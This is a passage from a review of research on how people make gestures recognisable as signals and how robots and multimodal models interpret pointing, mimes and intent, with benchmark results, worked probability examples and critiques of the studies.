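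In the model, a plain move into the empty half of the screen would have been enough to signal, but most signals included more. Of those in the bottom half of the first screen, 84.6 per cent also included repeated movements, such as swinging or circling the arm, and another 6.6 per cent held the arm still. The model's observer knows where every goal is and never sees anyone overshoot, whereas a real partner might mistake one brief movement for a slip of the mouse. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out speed and sharp turns, and that its observer waits for the movement to finish before judging it. An observer who judged sooner would prefer a movement that starts away from the buttons.

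Established gestures also look unlike ordinary actions. For *Emblems and Improvised Gestures are Structured to Guide their Own Detection*, Royka, Heuser and colleagues collected 271 emblems from around the world. Five coders rated each from 0 to 10 for how uncommon the movement would be if it were not a gesture. About 96 per cent had an average score above 5, and roughly half of those involved repetition. The coders had to imagine that familiar gestures were not gestures, which may have raised the scores. Most of the 12 exceptions looked like scratching or resting, and this resemblance can help keep a message private. Scratching under one eye, for example, can tell a companion that somebody nearby is stealing without alerting the thief.

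These studies show that senders make their signals look different from ordinary action, but not that they do so by working out what an observer will think. A participant who simply did something she would never do while pressing buttons would have produced much the same results.

### Breaking expectations without reading minds

*Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar but simpler account. It proposes that people without a shared language rely on expectations everyone has about movement, such as that a moving thing will keep going the same way. The sender breaks those expectations at the point she wants the other person to notice.

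Buidze and colleagues' evidence comes from the Tacit Communication Game, in which two players share a small grid. Each has a goal square, but only the sender knows both. She moves her token through the receiver's square and on to her own, and the receiver must work out from her path which square is his. If he gets it right, both players earn ten points minus the number of steps she took. He watches a replay in which every step lasts 1.2 seconds, so she cannot mark his square by pausing there. The researchers tested 29 pairs of players and then another 31, and each pair played 120 rounds.

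| Sender's path | Share of messages (first sample, second sample) | Receiver found his square |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the receiver's square and backs out ("enter-exit") | 64%, 55% | 87%, 88% |
| Goes back and forth between his square and the next ("wiggly") | 21%, 27% | 63%, 76% |
| Passes straight through ("pass-by") | 15%, 18% | 42%, 29% |

The success rates are more informative than the shares, because the best path depends on whether the receiver's square lies on the sender's shortest route, and the paper gives contradictory figures for how often it did.

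The researchers' "Surprise model" measures how unexpected each step is:

surprise = −log₂ P(step)

A step with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. The probability combines two expectations. The first is that the token will keep going forward more often than it turns, and will reverse least often. The second is that it will get closer to the sender's own goal, so the model divides a square's weight by a constant, α, for every step between that square and the goal. The table uses round numbers close to those that fitted the players, with α = 2. It assumes that going forward or left takes the sender one step closer to her goal, while going right or back takes her one step further away.

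| Next step | Probability from direction alone | Surprise (bits) | Probability with her goal included | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.4 |
| Left | 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| Right | 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| Back | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 5.0 |

The simulated sender favours surprising steps until she reaches the receiver's square, but weighs them against the points she would lose by taking them. She then takes the shortest route to her own goal.

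This model fitted about 80 per cent of the human senders best in the first sample and 78 per cent in the second. Its only competitors were two reduced versions of itself, one without the expectation about direction and one without the expectation about the sender's goal. Buidze and colleagues could not calculate how well a mind-reading model fitted each person, so they compared only its simulated messages with the human ones, and the two did not resemble each other. The formal comparison therefore shows that both expectations matter, but not that surprise explains people's messages better than mind-reading does.

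The receivers' pupils widened more at steps that were surprising under the model, and their brain activity also tracked surprise. Either account would predict this, because a token that doubles back is surprising to watch however the sender came up with the idea.

### A direct contest between the two accounts

A companion study compared the accounts more directly. For Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025), in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, 40 people played the receiver with four simulated senders, 30 rounds each. One sender used the Surprise model. The other three had different levels of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what someone else thinks:

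- The level-0 sender takes the shortest path that goes through both goals.
- The level-1 sender expects the receiver to guess at random among the squares she visits, so she visits as few different squares as possible. Cutting five candidates to four raises his chance from 20 to 25 per cent.
- The level-2 sender expects the receiver to think about shorter routes she could have taken and to rule out the squares on them. She makes a detour that leaves only his square unexplained.

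Receivers found their square in 67 per cent of rounds with the Surprise sender and 78 per cent with the level-2 sender. They were significantly more accurate with either of these senders than with the other two. They also responded faster to the level-2 sender, averaging 1.83 seconds compared with 2.26 for the Surprise sender.

Buidze and colleagues conclude that surprise works about as well as level-2 reasoning, but their results don't establish this. They report the p-value for the difference in accuracy only as above 0.001, a range that includes many results psychologists would normally call significant. Starting from even odds, their Bayesian test gave a 39 per cent probability that the two senders were equally effective, which is weak evidence that they were not. A gap of 11 percentage points would matter to anyone relying on the signals.

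They also report that the Surprise sender's messages were the most like those of human senders. However, it sent wiggly messages 66 per cent of the time and enter-exit messages 33 per cent of the time, whereas people in the earlier study preferred enter-exit messages overall. A different mix of goal layouts might explain the discrepancy. The receivers' accuracy shows which messages are easy to understand, but it doesn't show how human senders come up with them.

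The two accounts are also more similar than their names suggest. Buidze and colleagues acknowledge that a sender who wants to surprise someone must have an idea of what that person expects. In the Surprise model, this idea is a fixed assumption about movement that applies to everyone, whereas a mind-reading sender can revise her view of a particular observer, for instance after a mistake.

### Correcting a misunderstanding

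In *Recipient design in human communication*, Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) looked at what senders do after such mistakes. They analysed 46 people playing an earlier version of the game, in which the receiver had to put his token on the right square and also turn it the right way. Senders usually marked the square by pausing on it. Many showed the direction by wiggling between that square and a neighbouring one. Players swapped roles after every round, so the researchers compared each sender's signal with the one she had given two rounds before.

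When the receiver had got only the square wrong, senders lengthened their next pause by about 12 per cent relative to the time they spent on other squares. When he had got both the square and the direction wrong, the pause did not change significantly, but senders spent about 9 per cent less time on the neighbouring square. If senders followed simple rules, they should have paused longer in both cases.

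Blokpoel and colleagues found a reason for this in the receivers' errors. Receivers who made both mistakes had typically confused the two ends of the wiggle, so they chose the neighbouring square and read the direction backwards from there. Hurrying through the neighbouring square makes that confusion less likely. The senders seemed to be correcting the cause of the mistake, which suggests they had thought about how the receiver interpreted them.

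The statistical evidence is fragile, since the study tested six effects and these two had p-values just under 0.04 and 0.03. The pause also lengthened slightly on average after double errors, and although that change was not significant, it does not necessarily differ from the effects that were. Even so, the change in the wiggle is hard to explain with the Surprise model, which doesn't account for what a particular receiver got wrong last time.

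### Signals that take no extra effort

Doubling back, wiggling and pausing all take the sender extra time or effort. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023) argue in *Guiding Inference* that people use such inefficient movements only when an efficient action would not be clear enough, whereas researchers have often treated inefficiency as central to signalling. In their example, an office worker is on her way to the copy room. One corridor also leads to the break room and another leads only to the copy room, so she can take the second to show her boss that she is working.

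Eighty people moved a character around grids to collect one of three fruits. The researchers told some of them, the signallers, that other people would later watch their moves one at a time and try to guess the fruit as early as possible. In both groups combined, 94 per cent of paths were as short as they could be, and the signallers' paths were no longer than the others'. But the signallers revealed their goal sooner, as measured by a goal-inference model applied move by move. When two first steps were equally efficient, they tended to pick the one that ruled out the other fruits.

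A simplified case shows how much such a step reveals. The target is to the right and further down, and another fruit is directly below the starting point. Someone who wants the target but isn't signalling is equally likely to begin by going right or down. If she goes right, the observer can rule out the fruit below. If she goes down, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the fruit below, because everyone who wants that one goes down.

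The same step is much weaker evidence about whether she is signalling. A signaller always goes right here, but a non-signaller also does so half the time, so the step only doubles the odds that she is signalling. An observer who starts out believing there is a 2 per cent chance that she is signalling would need to see six independent choices like this before considering it more likely than not. By contrast, a single movement that no physical goal explains could be enough to convince the observer of this.

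People can nevertheless detect these signals when they look for them. In a second experiment, 41 observers watched 24 paths and rated whether each player had been signalling. Their average ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often each path had come from the signalling group. Royka and colleagues had told the observers that some players were signalling, and they leave open whether anyone would notice without that hint. They also point out that the players had to reveal only their goal, not that they were communicating. A sender who needs the observer to recognise a message may still have to do something inefficient.

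### What speed and stillness reveal

A sender can also change the timing of a movement without changing where it goes. In *Communicative knowledge pervasively influences sensorimotor computations* (Murillo Oosterwijk, de Boer and colleagues, 2017), 13 people each sat between two others and pointed at one of three coloured signs to give one neighbour part of a code. In some rounds, they believed that a computer read the movement and displayed the answer, so pointing worked like pressing a button. In the others, they believed that a wire was broken and the neighbour had to interpret the pointing herself.

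People held their finger near the sign for 426 milliseconds on average when the neighbour had to interpret the gesture, and for 225 milliseconds when the computer did. The difference was largest for the middle sign, which was the hardest to single out. The time they took to move the finger forward did not differ significantly. *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction* (Holler, 2022) cites another experiment in which communicative points were both slower and held for longer. Holding time therefore looks like the more consistent cue.

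The finger's final position also depended on where the neighbour sat. When the neighbour had to interpret the point, it ended 1.7 millimetres further to the right for a neighbour on the right than for one on the left. When the computer had to interpret it, the difference was 0.5 millimetres. Holding time did not depend on where the neighbour sat. Murillo Oosterwijk and colleagues suggest that people use the hold to show that a movement is communicative, and tailor the path to the particular person. In *Recipient Design in Communicative Pointing*, Winner, Selen and colleagues (2019) likewise found that communicative points revealed their target early in the movement, but reliably only from the addressee's viewpoint. A robot watching from the side may therefore miss this early cue. It is more likely to detect the hold, since 200 extra milliseconds last for six frames of ordinary video.

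A change of speed is harder to interpret. People reach higher speeds when they aim at distant targets, so an unusually fast movement could stand for "far". Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions* with animations of a sliding box. They told 50 observers that the person moving the box had tried to help others guess whether it was going to a near or far target. When the box slid towards the hidden targets themselves, observers matched fast movements with the far target.

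In another condition, the box stopped halfway, vanished and reappeared at one of the targets. Each observer still interpreted speed consistently, but about half took a fast movement to mean a near target. A second experiment with 49 people showed that observers could tell the fast and slow movements apart in both conditions, so they disagreed about what the speed meant. A robot could likewise misread a person who hurries through the first part of a task to show what comes next. It would need to learn what speed means to that person before relying on it.

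### Choosing which sender to expect

For an improvised signal in surroundings that both people can see, the recursive model and the Surprise model often predict similar movements. The Surprise model needs less computation because it builds a path one step at a time, whereas the theory-of-mind senders in the game search through whole paths. But unlike a robot in a house, every receiver in that game knew that a message was coming. The robot can't infer from surprise alone that a movement is a message, so it still has to check for ordinary goals first, as the observer in the recursive model does.

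After a misunderstanding, the robot should expect the sender to respond to its particular mistake. Suppose a person wiggles a finger between two boxes, the robot fetches the wrong one, and she repeats the gesture but barely moves her finger towards that box. A robot that remembers its mistake can recognise the change as a correction, while one that treats the gesture as a new signal sees only a slightly different wiggle.

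A person who is busy with a task may signal through her choice between equally good routes, so the robot has to consider the other efficient routes she could have taken. Habits can mislead it here too, since someone who always turns right would look more and more like a signaller. Conventional gestures need less of this reasoning, because the sender has usually learned the form rather than invented it. A robot that assumes every sender makes her signals obvious will miss covert ones, such as the scratch under the eye.

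The robot can also overestimate how carefully a sender has considered what it can see. In the garden, the washing line lowered the probability that the raised arm was a signal from 0.83 to 0.14. A thoughtful sender would realise that the line gives her arm an ordinary explanation, and would probably wave from the open lawn instead. If that lowers the probability that she would raise her arm by the line when signalling from 0.2 to 0.05, the probability that she is signalling falls to 0.04. This estimate is sensible if she has considered what the robot can see, but if she hasn't thought about the line, 0.14 was the better estimate and the robot has become too confident that she wants nothing from it.

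## Identifying what a point or a mime refers to

Once the robot has correctly decided that the woman at the table is signalling, it still has to find the referent, which is the thing she is pointing at or the action she is miming. If it gets the referent wrong, for example by looking at the wrong mug, it has little hope of working out what she wants. Even after finding the right referent, it still has to infer what she wants.

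### Why the forearm is a poor guide

The simplest way to interpret a point is to extend the line from elbow to wrist until it meets something. *Understanding Embodied Reference with Touch-Line Transformer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this line often misses the target. The paper builds on O'Madagain and colleagues (2019), who argued that people point as if they were reaching out to touch the target. Pointing this way puts the fingertip between the eye and the target, so the line to follow, which Li, Chen and colleagues call the virtual touch line, runs from the eye through the fingertip.

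The two lines cross near the fingertip, so they agree about anything within touching distance and separate beyond it. Imagine a woman standing with her shoulder 20 centimetres below her eyes. She holds her arm straight, with the fingertip 60 centimetres in front of her, and points at a mug 3 metres away. At the mug, the distance between the lines is

gap = 20 × (300 − 60) ÷ 60 = 80 cm

A robot that extended the line of her arm would look 80 centimetres above the mug. If the mug were only 1.2 metres away, the robot would look 20 centimetres too high.

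People make the same mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Herbort and Kunde in which observers followed the line of the arm and finger, although the people pointing had lined up their fingertips with the target by eye. Telling observers to use the line from the pointer's eye to the fingertip reduced the error. A robot that learned from observers' guesses about where someone was pointing could also learn their error.

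Motion capture also shows that the forearm is an unreliable guide to what someone is pointing at. In *Towards Context-Aware Human-like Pointing Gestures with RL Motion Imitation*, Deichler, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded one actor pointing 83 times at single targets in different positions. They compared the direction of the forearm with the direction from the hand to the target, and on average neither arm came close to full alignment. How far they fell short is uncertain, because the paper gives two formulas that could have produced its alignment score, and one of them would give a perfectly aligned arm only 0.63 out of 1. The researchers did not test the line from the eye.

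Li, Chen and colleagues compared the two lines using photographs of people pointing at objects and describing them in words. They trained several versions of a model to draw a box around the referent. Two versions also had to predict one of the lines, and were penalized during training if they chose an object farther from the line than the referent was. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold.

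| Version | Correct at 0.25 | Correct at 0.5 | Correct at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line | 64.9% | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| Elbow to wrist | 69.5% | 60.7% | 35.5% |
| Eye to fingertip | 71.1% | 63.5% | 39.0% |
| People | 94.2% | 85.8% | 53.3% |

Using the line from the eye improved the model's results at every threshold, while using the forearm line worsened them at the strictest one. In the photographs, the object being pointed at was typically about 8 degrees off the line from the eye and 17 degrees off the forearm line. Even the line from the eye closed only a small part of the gap between the model's performance and people's.

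### From a line to an object

A line gives a direction but no distance, so it can pass through several objects. In one of Li, Chen and colleagues' examples, it passes through two bottles, and the model cannot tell which is the body lotion. Small objects are also harder. At the 0.5 threshold, the model that uses the line from the eye found 47 per cent of small objects and 73 per cent of large ones, while people found 81 and 89 per cent.

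Because pointing is imprecise, many robot systems replace the line with a cone or a spread of probabilities, as *MIGU* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. A simple version fits into the Bayesian rule as a likelihood:

P(point | object) ∝ exp(−angle² ÷ 2σ²)

Here "angle" is how far the object lies off the line, and σ (sigma) is the typical size of a pointing error. Suppose one mug is 3 degrees off the line and another is 9 degrees off, and the robot initially considers them equally likely to be the target. If σ is 6 degrees, the probability that the person means the first mug is 73 per cent. If σ is 3 degrees, it rises to 98 per cent. A robot that overestimates how accurately people point will therefore be too sure of its choice.

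The line from the eye also requires the robot to see both the eye and the fingertip. *MIGU* notes that the relevant body parts may be partly or entirely outside a robot's camera view.

### Pointing seen through smart glasses

Three tests published in 2026 evaluate multimodal models, which are language models that also take in images or video. The tests use pictures from the viewpoint of the person pointing, as a camera in smart glasses would record them.

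*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced EgoPoint-Bench, in which a model answers questions such as "How do I use this?" about pictures of a hand pointing at something. The test has 1,929 questions about simulated scenes and 1,162 about real scenes that eight volunteers recorded in places such as shops, flats and zoos. Some questions are multiple choice, and GPT-4o grades the model's free-form answers to the rest.

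*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, March 2026) introduced EgoPointVQA, a video test with 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 real clips. Some cover several pointing gestures in a row. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced EgoPoint-Ground, in which the model receives a picture, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "that boy", and must draw a box around the target. Nearly two-thirds of the pictures contain at least two objects of the same kind.

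| Test | Model and release date | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPoint-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 62.7% | 95.9% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 62.3% | |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B (October 2025) | 60.5% | |
| | GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) | 59.3% | |
| | GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 58.8% | |
| EgoPointVQA | Qwen3-VL-32B (October 2025) | 67.5% | not given |
| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 62.6% | |
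| | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 46.8% | |
| EgoPoint-Ground, real pictures, 0.5 threshold | Qwen3-VL-8B (October 2025) | 70.1% | 91.8% |

Random guessing scores about 30 per cent on the choice questions in EgoPoint-Bench and 26 per cent on EgoPointVQA. None of the models in the table had special training on pointing. No scores on these tests appear to have been published for models released in the second half of 2026, so the table shows how models performed about a year ago and may understate what current ones can do.

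The averages combine some very different scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72 per cent on the real pictures in EgoPoint-Bench but only 56 per cent on the simulated ones, while people scored about 96 per cent on both. For the real pictures, volunteers filmed things that interested them, which may have made the targets easier to guess. In EgoPointVQA, GPT-5 was right 76 per cent of the time when identifying a single pointed-at object, but only 54 per cent of the time when asked about the order of several points.

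All these questions also remove part of the ambiguity by indicating which kind of thing to look for. A person pointing at a mug may mean the mug or something else, such as its colour, but a model asked to draw a box around an object, or to say what colour "this" is, doesn't have to work out which.

### Signs that a model is not following the finger

Li, Gao and colleagues sorted 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B by hand. The two most common errors were choosing an object right next to the finger and ignoring the gesture in favor of something eye-catching or far away. Less often, the model found the right object but answered the question about it incorrectly. In one example, a person points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one in the picture, and both models get it wrong. Scenes like this can test whether a model follows the direction of the finger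 or chooses whatever is next to it, because the two methods give different answers.

A tester can check whether a model uses the gesture by removing it from the input. Li, Chen and colleagues erased the people from their photographs and used the edited images to train the version of their model without a line. At the 0.5 threshold, it still found 51.3 per cent of the referents, compared with 57.4 per cent when the people were visible, so most of its success didn't depend on seeing anyone point.

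The researchers also tested reliance on words by replacing every description with "object". The model that used the line from the eye dropped from 63.5 to 25.3 per cent. Retraining it on "object" raised its score to 41.7 per cent, but the version without a line did about as well after the same retraining (42.1 per cent). A model that has to rely on the picture can apparently learn to use the gesture without a line, though it scores lower than with a helpful description.

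Li, Liu and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of the phrase and the hand's position in EgoPoint-Ground by giving models only one of them. Qwen3-VL-4B (October 2025) found 56.6 per cent of the targets with neither. The hand's position alone raised this by less than five points, to 61.2 per cent, and the phrase alone raised it to 68.4 per cent.

They conclude that models rely on language and understand the geometry poorly. The test doesn't fully separate language from gesture, because the hand was still visible in the picture when the model did not receive its position. People scored 92.6 per cent with the phrase alone, which would be hard without looking at the hand when a picture contains two boys and the phrase is "that boy". Erasing the hand, as Li, Chen and colleagues erased the whole person, would give a clearer answer.

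### What training on pointing repairs

Li, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned several models, which means they trained existing models further, using only simulated examples of pointing. Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 58.3 to 82.2 per cent on simulated pictures, but only from 64.3 to 71.8 per cent on real ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on real pictures without this training.

On the real pictures, the improvement was smallest for questions about what the object is and what it looks like. The fine-tuned model's score on these rose from 56.4 to 62.1 per cent, while people scored 96.2. On questions about text on the object, its score fell from 79.7 to 73.4 per cent. The researchers report that a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 57 and 72 per cent of the errors they had sorted, depending on the type of error and picture, but these figures leave out any new errors the training introduced.

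Li, Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on real pictures to the greater variety of real pointing and to complications such as arms in the background. The simulation's geometry may also contribute, because it places the hand low in the picture and turns the index finger towards the object, like an arrow. Someone who points as if to touch the object would instead raise her fingertip until it almost covered the object from her own viewpoint, and a model trained on the simulated hands would have learned the wrong rule for interpreting her gesture.

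Choi and colleagues gave their models direct information about the hand. A separate program estimates the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame of video. A small network turns the resulting 63 coordinates into one "hand intent token", a unit of input that the language model receives alongside the image. If the program's confidence that it has found a hand is below 50 per cent, the model receives no token for that frame.

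InternVL3-8B (April 2025) correctly identified the pointed-at object 66.1 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 68.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.0 per cent after fine-tuning with the tokens. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip on each frame gave 70.2 per cent. The benefit of the tokens depended on the settings and disappeared when the program had to be 70 per cent confident before adding one (64.9 per cent).

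The movement before and after a point also seems to help. When Choi and colleagues gave the original InternVL3-8B only the clearest frame of each gesture, its accuracy fell from 66.1 to 61.3 per cent. A system given only still images also cannot measure how long a person holds a point, which is one sign that the person means it as a signal.

*PointVG-R* (June 2026) reports the largest improvement. Li, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B (January 2025) to find the hand, mark the base and tip of the finger, and draw a ray through them before choosing the target. The pictures came from EgoPoint-Ground, but this time the model did not receive the position of the hand.

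| Training | Correct at 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None on pointing | 49.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the steps | 69.4% |
| Steps, then reinforcement learning | 83.6% |
| People | 88.5% |

During reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers and training favours those that score well. Rewarding only the final box gave 79.2 per cent, so rewards for the intermediate steps added about four points. Most of that gain came from rewarding the model for finding the hand. However, InternVL-3.5-8B (August 2025) did worse after fine-tuning on these steps than after ordinary fine-tuning. The test pictures also came from the same mixture of real and artificial images as the training pictures, so the near-human score may not carry over to an unfamiliar home.

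### Reading a mime without its props

An observer can follow a point to its target, but has to recognise a mimed action from the movement alone. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with MIME, a set of 86 mimed actions such as shooting a basketball or playing a violin. To make it, the researchers recorded two actors with motion capture and transferred their movements to animated characters.

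Animation let the researchers change the scene while keeping the movement the same. The character shooting an invisible basketball could appear against a blank background, on a basketball court or in a living room. A model that relies on the movement should do about equally well in all three settings, while one that relies on the scene should do better on the court and worse in the living room. The table shows how often models and people named the action in their own words.

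| Model and release date | Blank background | Matching background | Misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 19.8% | 51.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini (July 2024) | 11.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (January 2025) | 5.8% | 38.4% | 1.2% |
| People | 89.5% | 89.2% | 93.4% |

The models relied heavily on the scene, which people did not need. Changing the character had a similar effect. When a figure in a spacesuit performed the mimes against a blank background, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to 8.1 per cent, while people scored 93.8 per cent. With the ordinary character and four answers to choose from, Gemini reached 52.3 per cent and people 99.6 per cent. The models had little trouble recognising the same actions in ordinary footage, such as a basketball shot with a ball.

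Cho and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to describe each movement before naming it. Against the blank background, its description was partly wrong in 54 per cent of cases and completely wrong in 16 per cent. In another 13 per cent, it described the movement correctly but named the wrong action, for example mistaking a baseball pitch for bowling. When the background was a concert hall, it mistook climbing for conducting an orchestra.

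The human scores come from unusually clear mimes, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of three authors could label without knowing the answer. By contrast, viewers in Gong and colleagues' study often could not name the purpose of a movement when the object was missing. A robot in a kitchen will also see many mimes that people would struggle to identify.

Training has not fixed these failures so far, but the attempt was very small. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 36 mimes at a time, and none of them then named any test mime correctly without answer choices. Showing GPT-4o Mini three worked examples raised its multiple-choice score from 41.9 to 74.4 per cent but slightly lowered its score without choices, so the examples may have helped it rule out wrong answers more than recognize the movement.

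A newer study suggests the difficulty extends to gestures that depict a shape. Ghaleb, Wong and Kobrock (2026), in *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue*, used recordings of Dutch speakers describing 16 unfamiliar objects to a partner. Given eight frames of a gesture, Qwen3-VL-32B picked the right object 6.3 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. Given only a transcript of the speech, it scored 19.1 per cent, and adding the gesture made no difference.

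The gestures did contain usable information. A model that Ghaleb and colleagues trained on the speakers' tracked joint positions chose the right object 20.4 per cent of the time from the gesture alone. It had the advantage of training on this task, but when the researchers also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, gestures still did not clearly help it.

For familiar hand signs, recognising the gesture may no longer be the main obstacle. *SafeGesture* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o (May 2024), on choosing the right safety response to a hand gesture in a particular setting. Telling the models which gesture it was raised their scores by at most 3.2 percentage points, and none got above 56.2 per cent. Always giving the most common answer for each setting, without looking at the picture, would have scored 58.3 per cent.

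## Working out what the sender wants

Suppose the robot has followed the woman's finger to the right mug. She might want it to bring her the mug, wash it, look at it, or be careful with it because the handle is cracked. Jiang, Stacy and colleagues (2021), in *Individual vs. Joint Perception*, quote Wittgenstein's instruction to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour, then to its number. The gesture could be the same all four times. Jiang and colleagues call pointing "overloaded", because one gesture can have many meanings, and "indirect", because the observer must still work out what to do about the thing pointed at. In an experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite, young children followed an adult's point to a toy and then either put it away or examined it, depending on the context.

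### Requests, information and shared feelings

Developmental psychologists, including Tomasello, distinguish three motives for pointing. Someone making a request wants the observer to do something for them, as when a man points to his empty glass. Someone informing wants the observer to know something useful, such as where the observer dropped his keys. Someone sharing an attitude wants the observer to join in their reaction, as when a child points at a passing train. A robot that took every point for a request would try to do something for the person even when they only wanted to inform it or share a reaction.

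A sender who wants to inform someone needs some idea of what he doesn't know, whereas one who wants to request something can simply keep gesturing until she gets it. Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024), in *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, tested whether 18-month-olds take a partner's knowledge into account. In their first experiment, with 24 infants, an experimenter put two toys in a line between herself and the infant and asked where "it" was. One of the toys could set off music and lights. When that toy stood behind the dull one, an ordinary point would have seemed to pick out the dull one, and infants pointed over or around it in 68 per cent of cases. They made such adjusted points in 9 per cent of cases when the toy they wanted was in front, and in 24 per cent when it stood alone at the far position.

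The next two experiments had 48 infants each. The researchers hid the toys under cups and varied what the partner knew about them.

| What the partner knew | Pointed at the toy | Adjusted the point when the toy was behind |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: saw the hiding | 48% | 24% |
| Experiment 2: did not see it | 70% | 37% |
| Experiment 3: saw the toys change places | 51% | 20% |
| Experiment 3: missed the change | 75% | 54% |

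The infants presumably wanted the toy just as much whoever was asking, so the differences suggest that they were responding to what their partner knew. The evidence is clearer in Experiment 3, because part of the effect on adjusted points in Experiment 2 came from trials with the toy in front, where infants made fewer adjusted points for the ignorant partner. Tauzin and colleagues left out 49 other infants from these experiments, nearly all because they pointed too rarely, so the results describe infants who point readily. In an earlier study with a similar set-up, great apes adjusted their points when the better food was further away, but no more often for a person who had not seen where it was.

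When their partner already knew, infants pointed at the toy only about half the time, about as often as if they had chosen a cup at random. Tauzin and colleagues suggest that infants saw little need to be clear with someone who already knew. If so, a point is weaker evidence when the sender thinks the observer knows the answer. An observer can also use its own knowledge to narrow down the motive. If the woman can see that the robot is looking at the mug, she is probably not telling it where the mug is, but she could still be asking for it or warning about it.

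### A point has to be worth making

Jiang and colleagues turn this idea into a model of relevance. They imagine two hunters walking through a forest. The younger one notices a broken stick and thinks nothing of it until the older one points to it. The younger hunter then realises that their prey broke the stick, because he can infer from the gesture that someone who knows more than he does thinks it matters.

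In the model, a point is worth as much as it improves what the observer goes on to do:

value of a point = expected outcome with the point − expected outcome without it

The sender predicts the observer's actions from his beliefs, which may be wrong, and judges their results by her own. Jiang and colleagues call this "Smithian" helping, after Adam Smith's view that we sympathise with people by imagining ourselves in their situation while keeping our own view of it. The sender then follows the noisy-rational rule, with α in place of β:

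P(point | situation) ∝ exp(α × (value − cost))

The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the situation from the pointing gesture. The value of pointing depends on how the observer will interpret it, so in the full model, the sender and observer must also reason recursively about each other.

The older hunter points for the younger one's benefit, and the unknown "situation" is a fact about the forest. The same calculation can handle requests if the unknown is what the sender wants and the value is what she gains. Suppose a robot is clearing the breakfast table when a woman points at her mug. She may want the robot to wash it, refill it, or be careful with its cracked handle. To use invented numbers, she gains 4 if pointing gets the robot to switch to washing or refilling, and 6 if it saves the handle. Pointing itself subtracts 1, not pointing is worth 0, and α is 1. If the robot is already about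 to do what she wants, pointing gains her nothing, so she points with a probability of only 0.27. Otherwise, the probability is 0.95 for washing or refilling and 0.99 for the handle.

| What she wants | Before she points | After, if the robot was about to wash the mug | After, if the robot was about to refill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash it | 60% | 30% | 76% |
| Refill it | 30% | 52% | 11% |
| Mind the handle | 10% | 18% | 13% |

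The gesture and the mug are the same in both cases, but the most likely meaning changes with the robot's plans. A robot that ignored its own plans would miss this difference. The example assumes that the woman can see what the robot is about to do and expects it to understand her.

### Testing the relevance model

Jiang and colleagues tested their model in a simulated hunt for a monster called the Wumpus, which hides in one of three places. From neighbouring squares, the hunter detects its stench 85 per cent of the time, but he also detects a stench 15 per cent of the time when the monster isn't near. He has one arrow, which earns 100 points if it hits and loses 100 if it misses. A guide knows where the monster is, but she can only point, or not point, at a stench the hunter has already smelled.

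The researchers compared three hunters. One ignored the guide, one treated each pointing gesture as smelling the same stench a second time, and one reasoned about why the guide had pointed. The third scored significantly higher than the second, so extra evidence about the smell does not fully explain the benefit.

Jiang and colleagues also report that the advantage disappeared when each step took 1 point or 9 points off the hunter's score. They had predicted this, because a hunter with a small penalty for moving gathers plenty of evidence himself, while one with a large penalty shoots in a hurry. However, their direct test of whether the advantage depended on the size of the penalty found no significant effect (p = 0.41), so the simulations support this prediction only weakly. The guide also chose her pointing gestures using the same model that the hunter used to interpret them. The results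 therefore show that the reasoning works between two agents who share it, but not that people point this way.

*A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (2025) tested a related model on people. A player crosses a grid of 25 squares that contains three hidden monsters. The player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for each monster, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. A helper who can see the monsters may point out only one of them before the player sets off. The model predicts the route the player would take without help and calculates how much each warning would improve the result, so it favours a monster on the player's likely path over one in a far corner. People tend to keep going in one direction and to head towards the goal, so the researchers first watched five people cross the grids without monsters to make the predicted routes realistic.

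The model accurately predicted which monster human helpers would point out, and did better than GPT-4 (March 2023), which is now several generations old. People also scored much higher, and rated the AI helper more highly, when it chose its warnings with the relevance model instead of a simpler rule. This is good evidence about what people choose to point out, but weaker evidence about how they interpret pointing, because in this game pointing at a square always meant that there was a monster on it.

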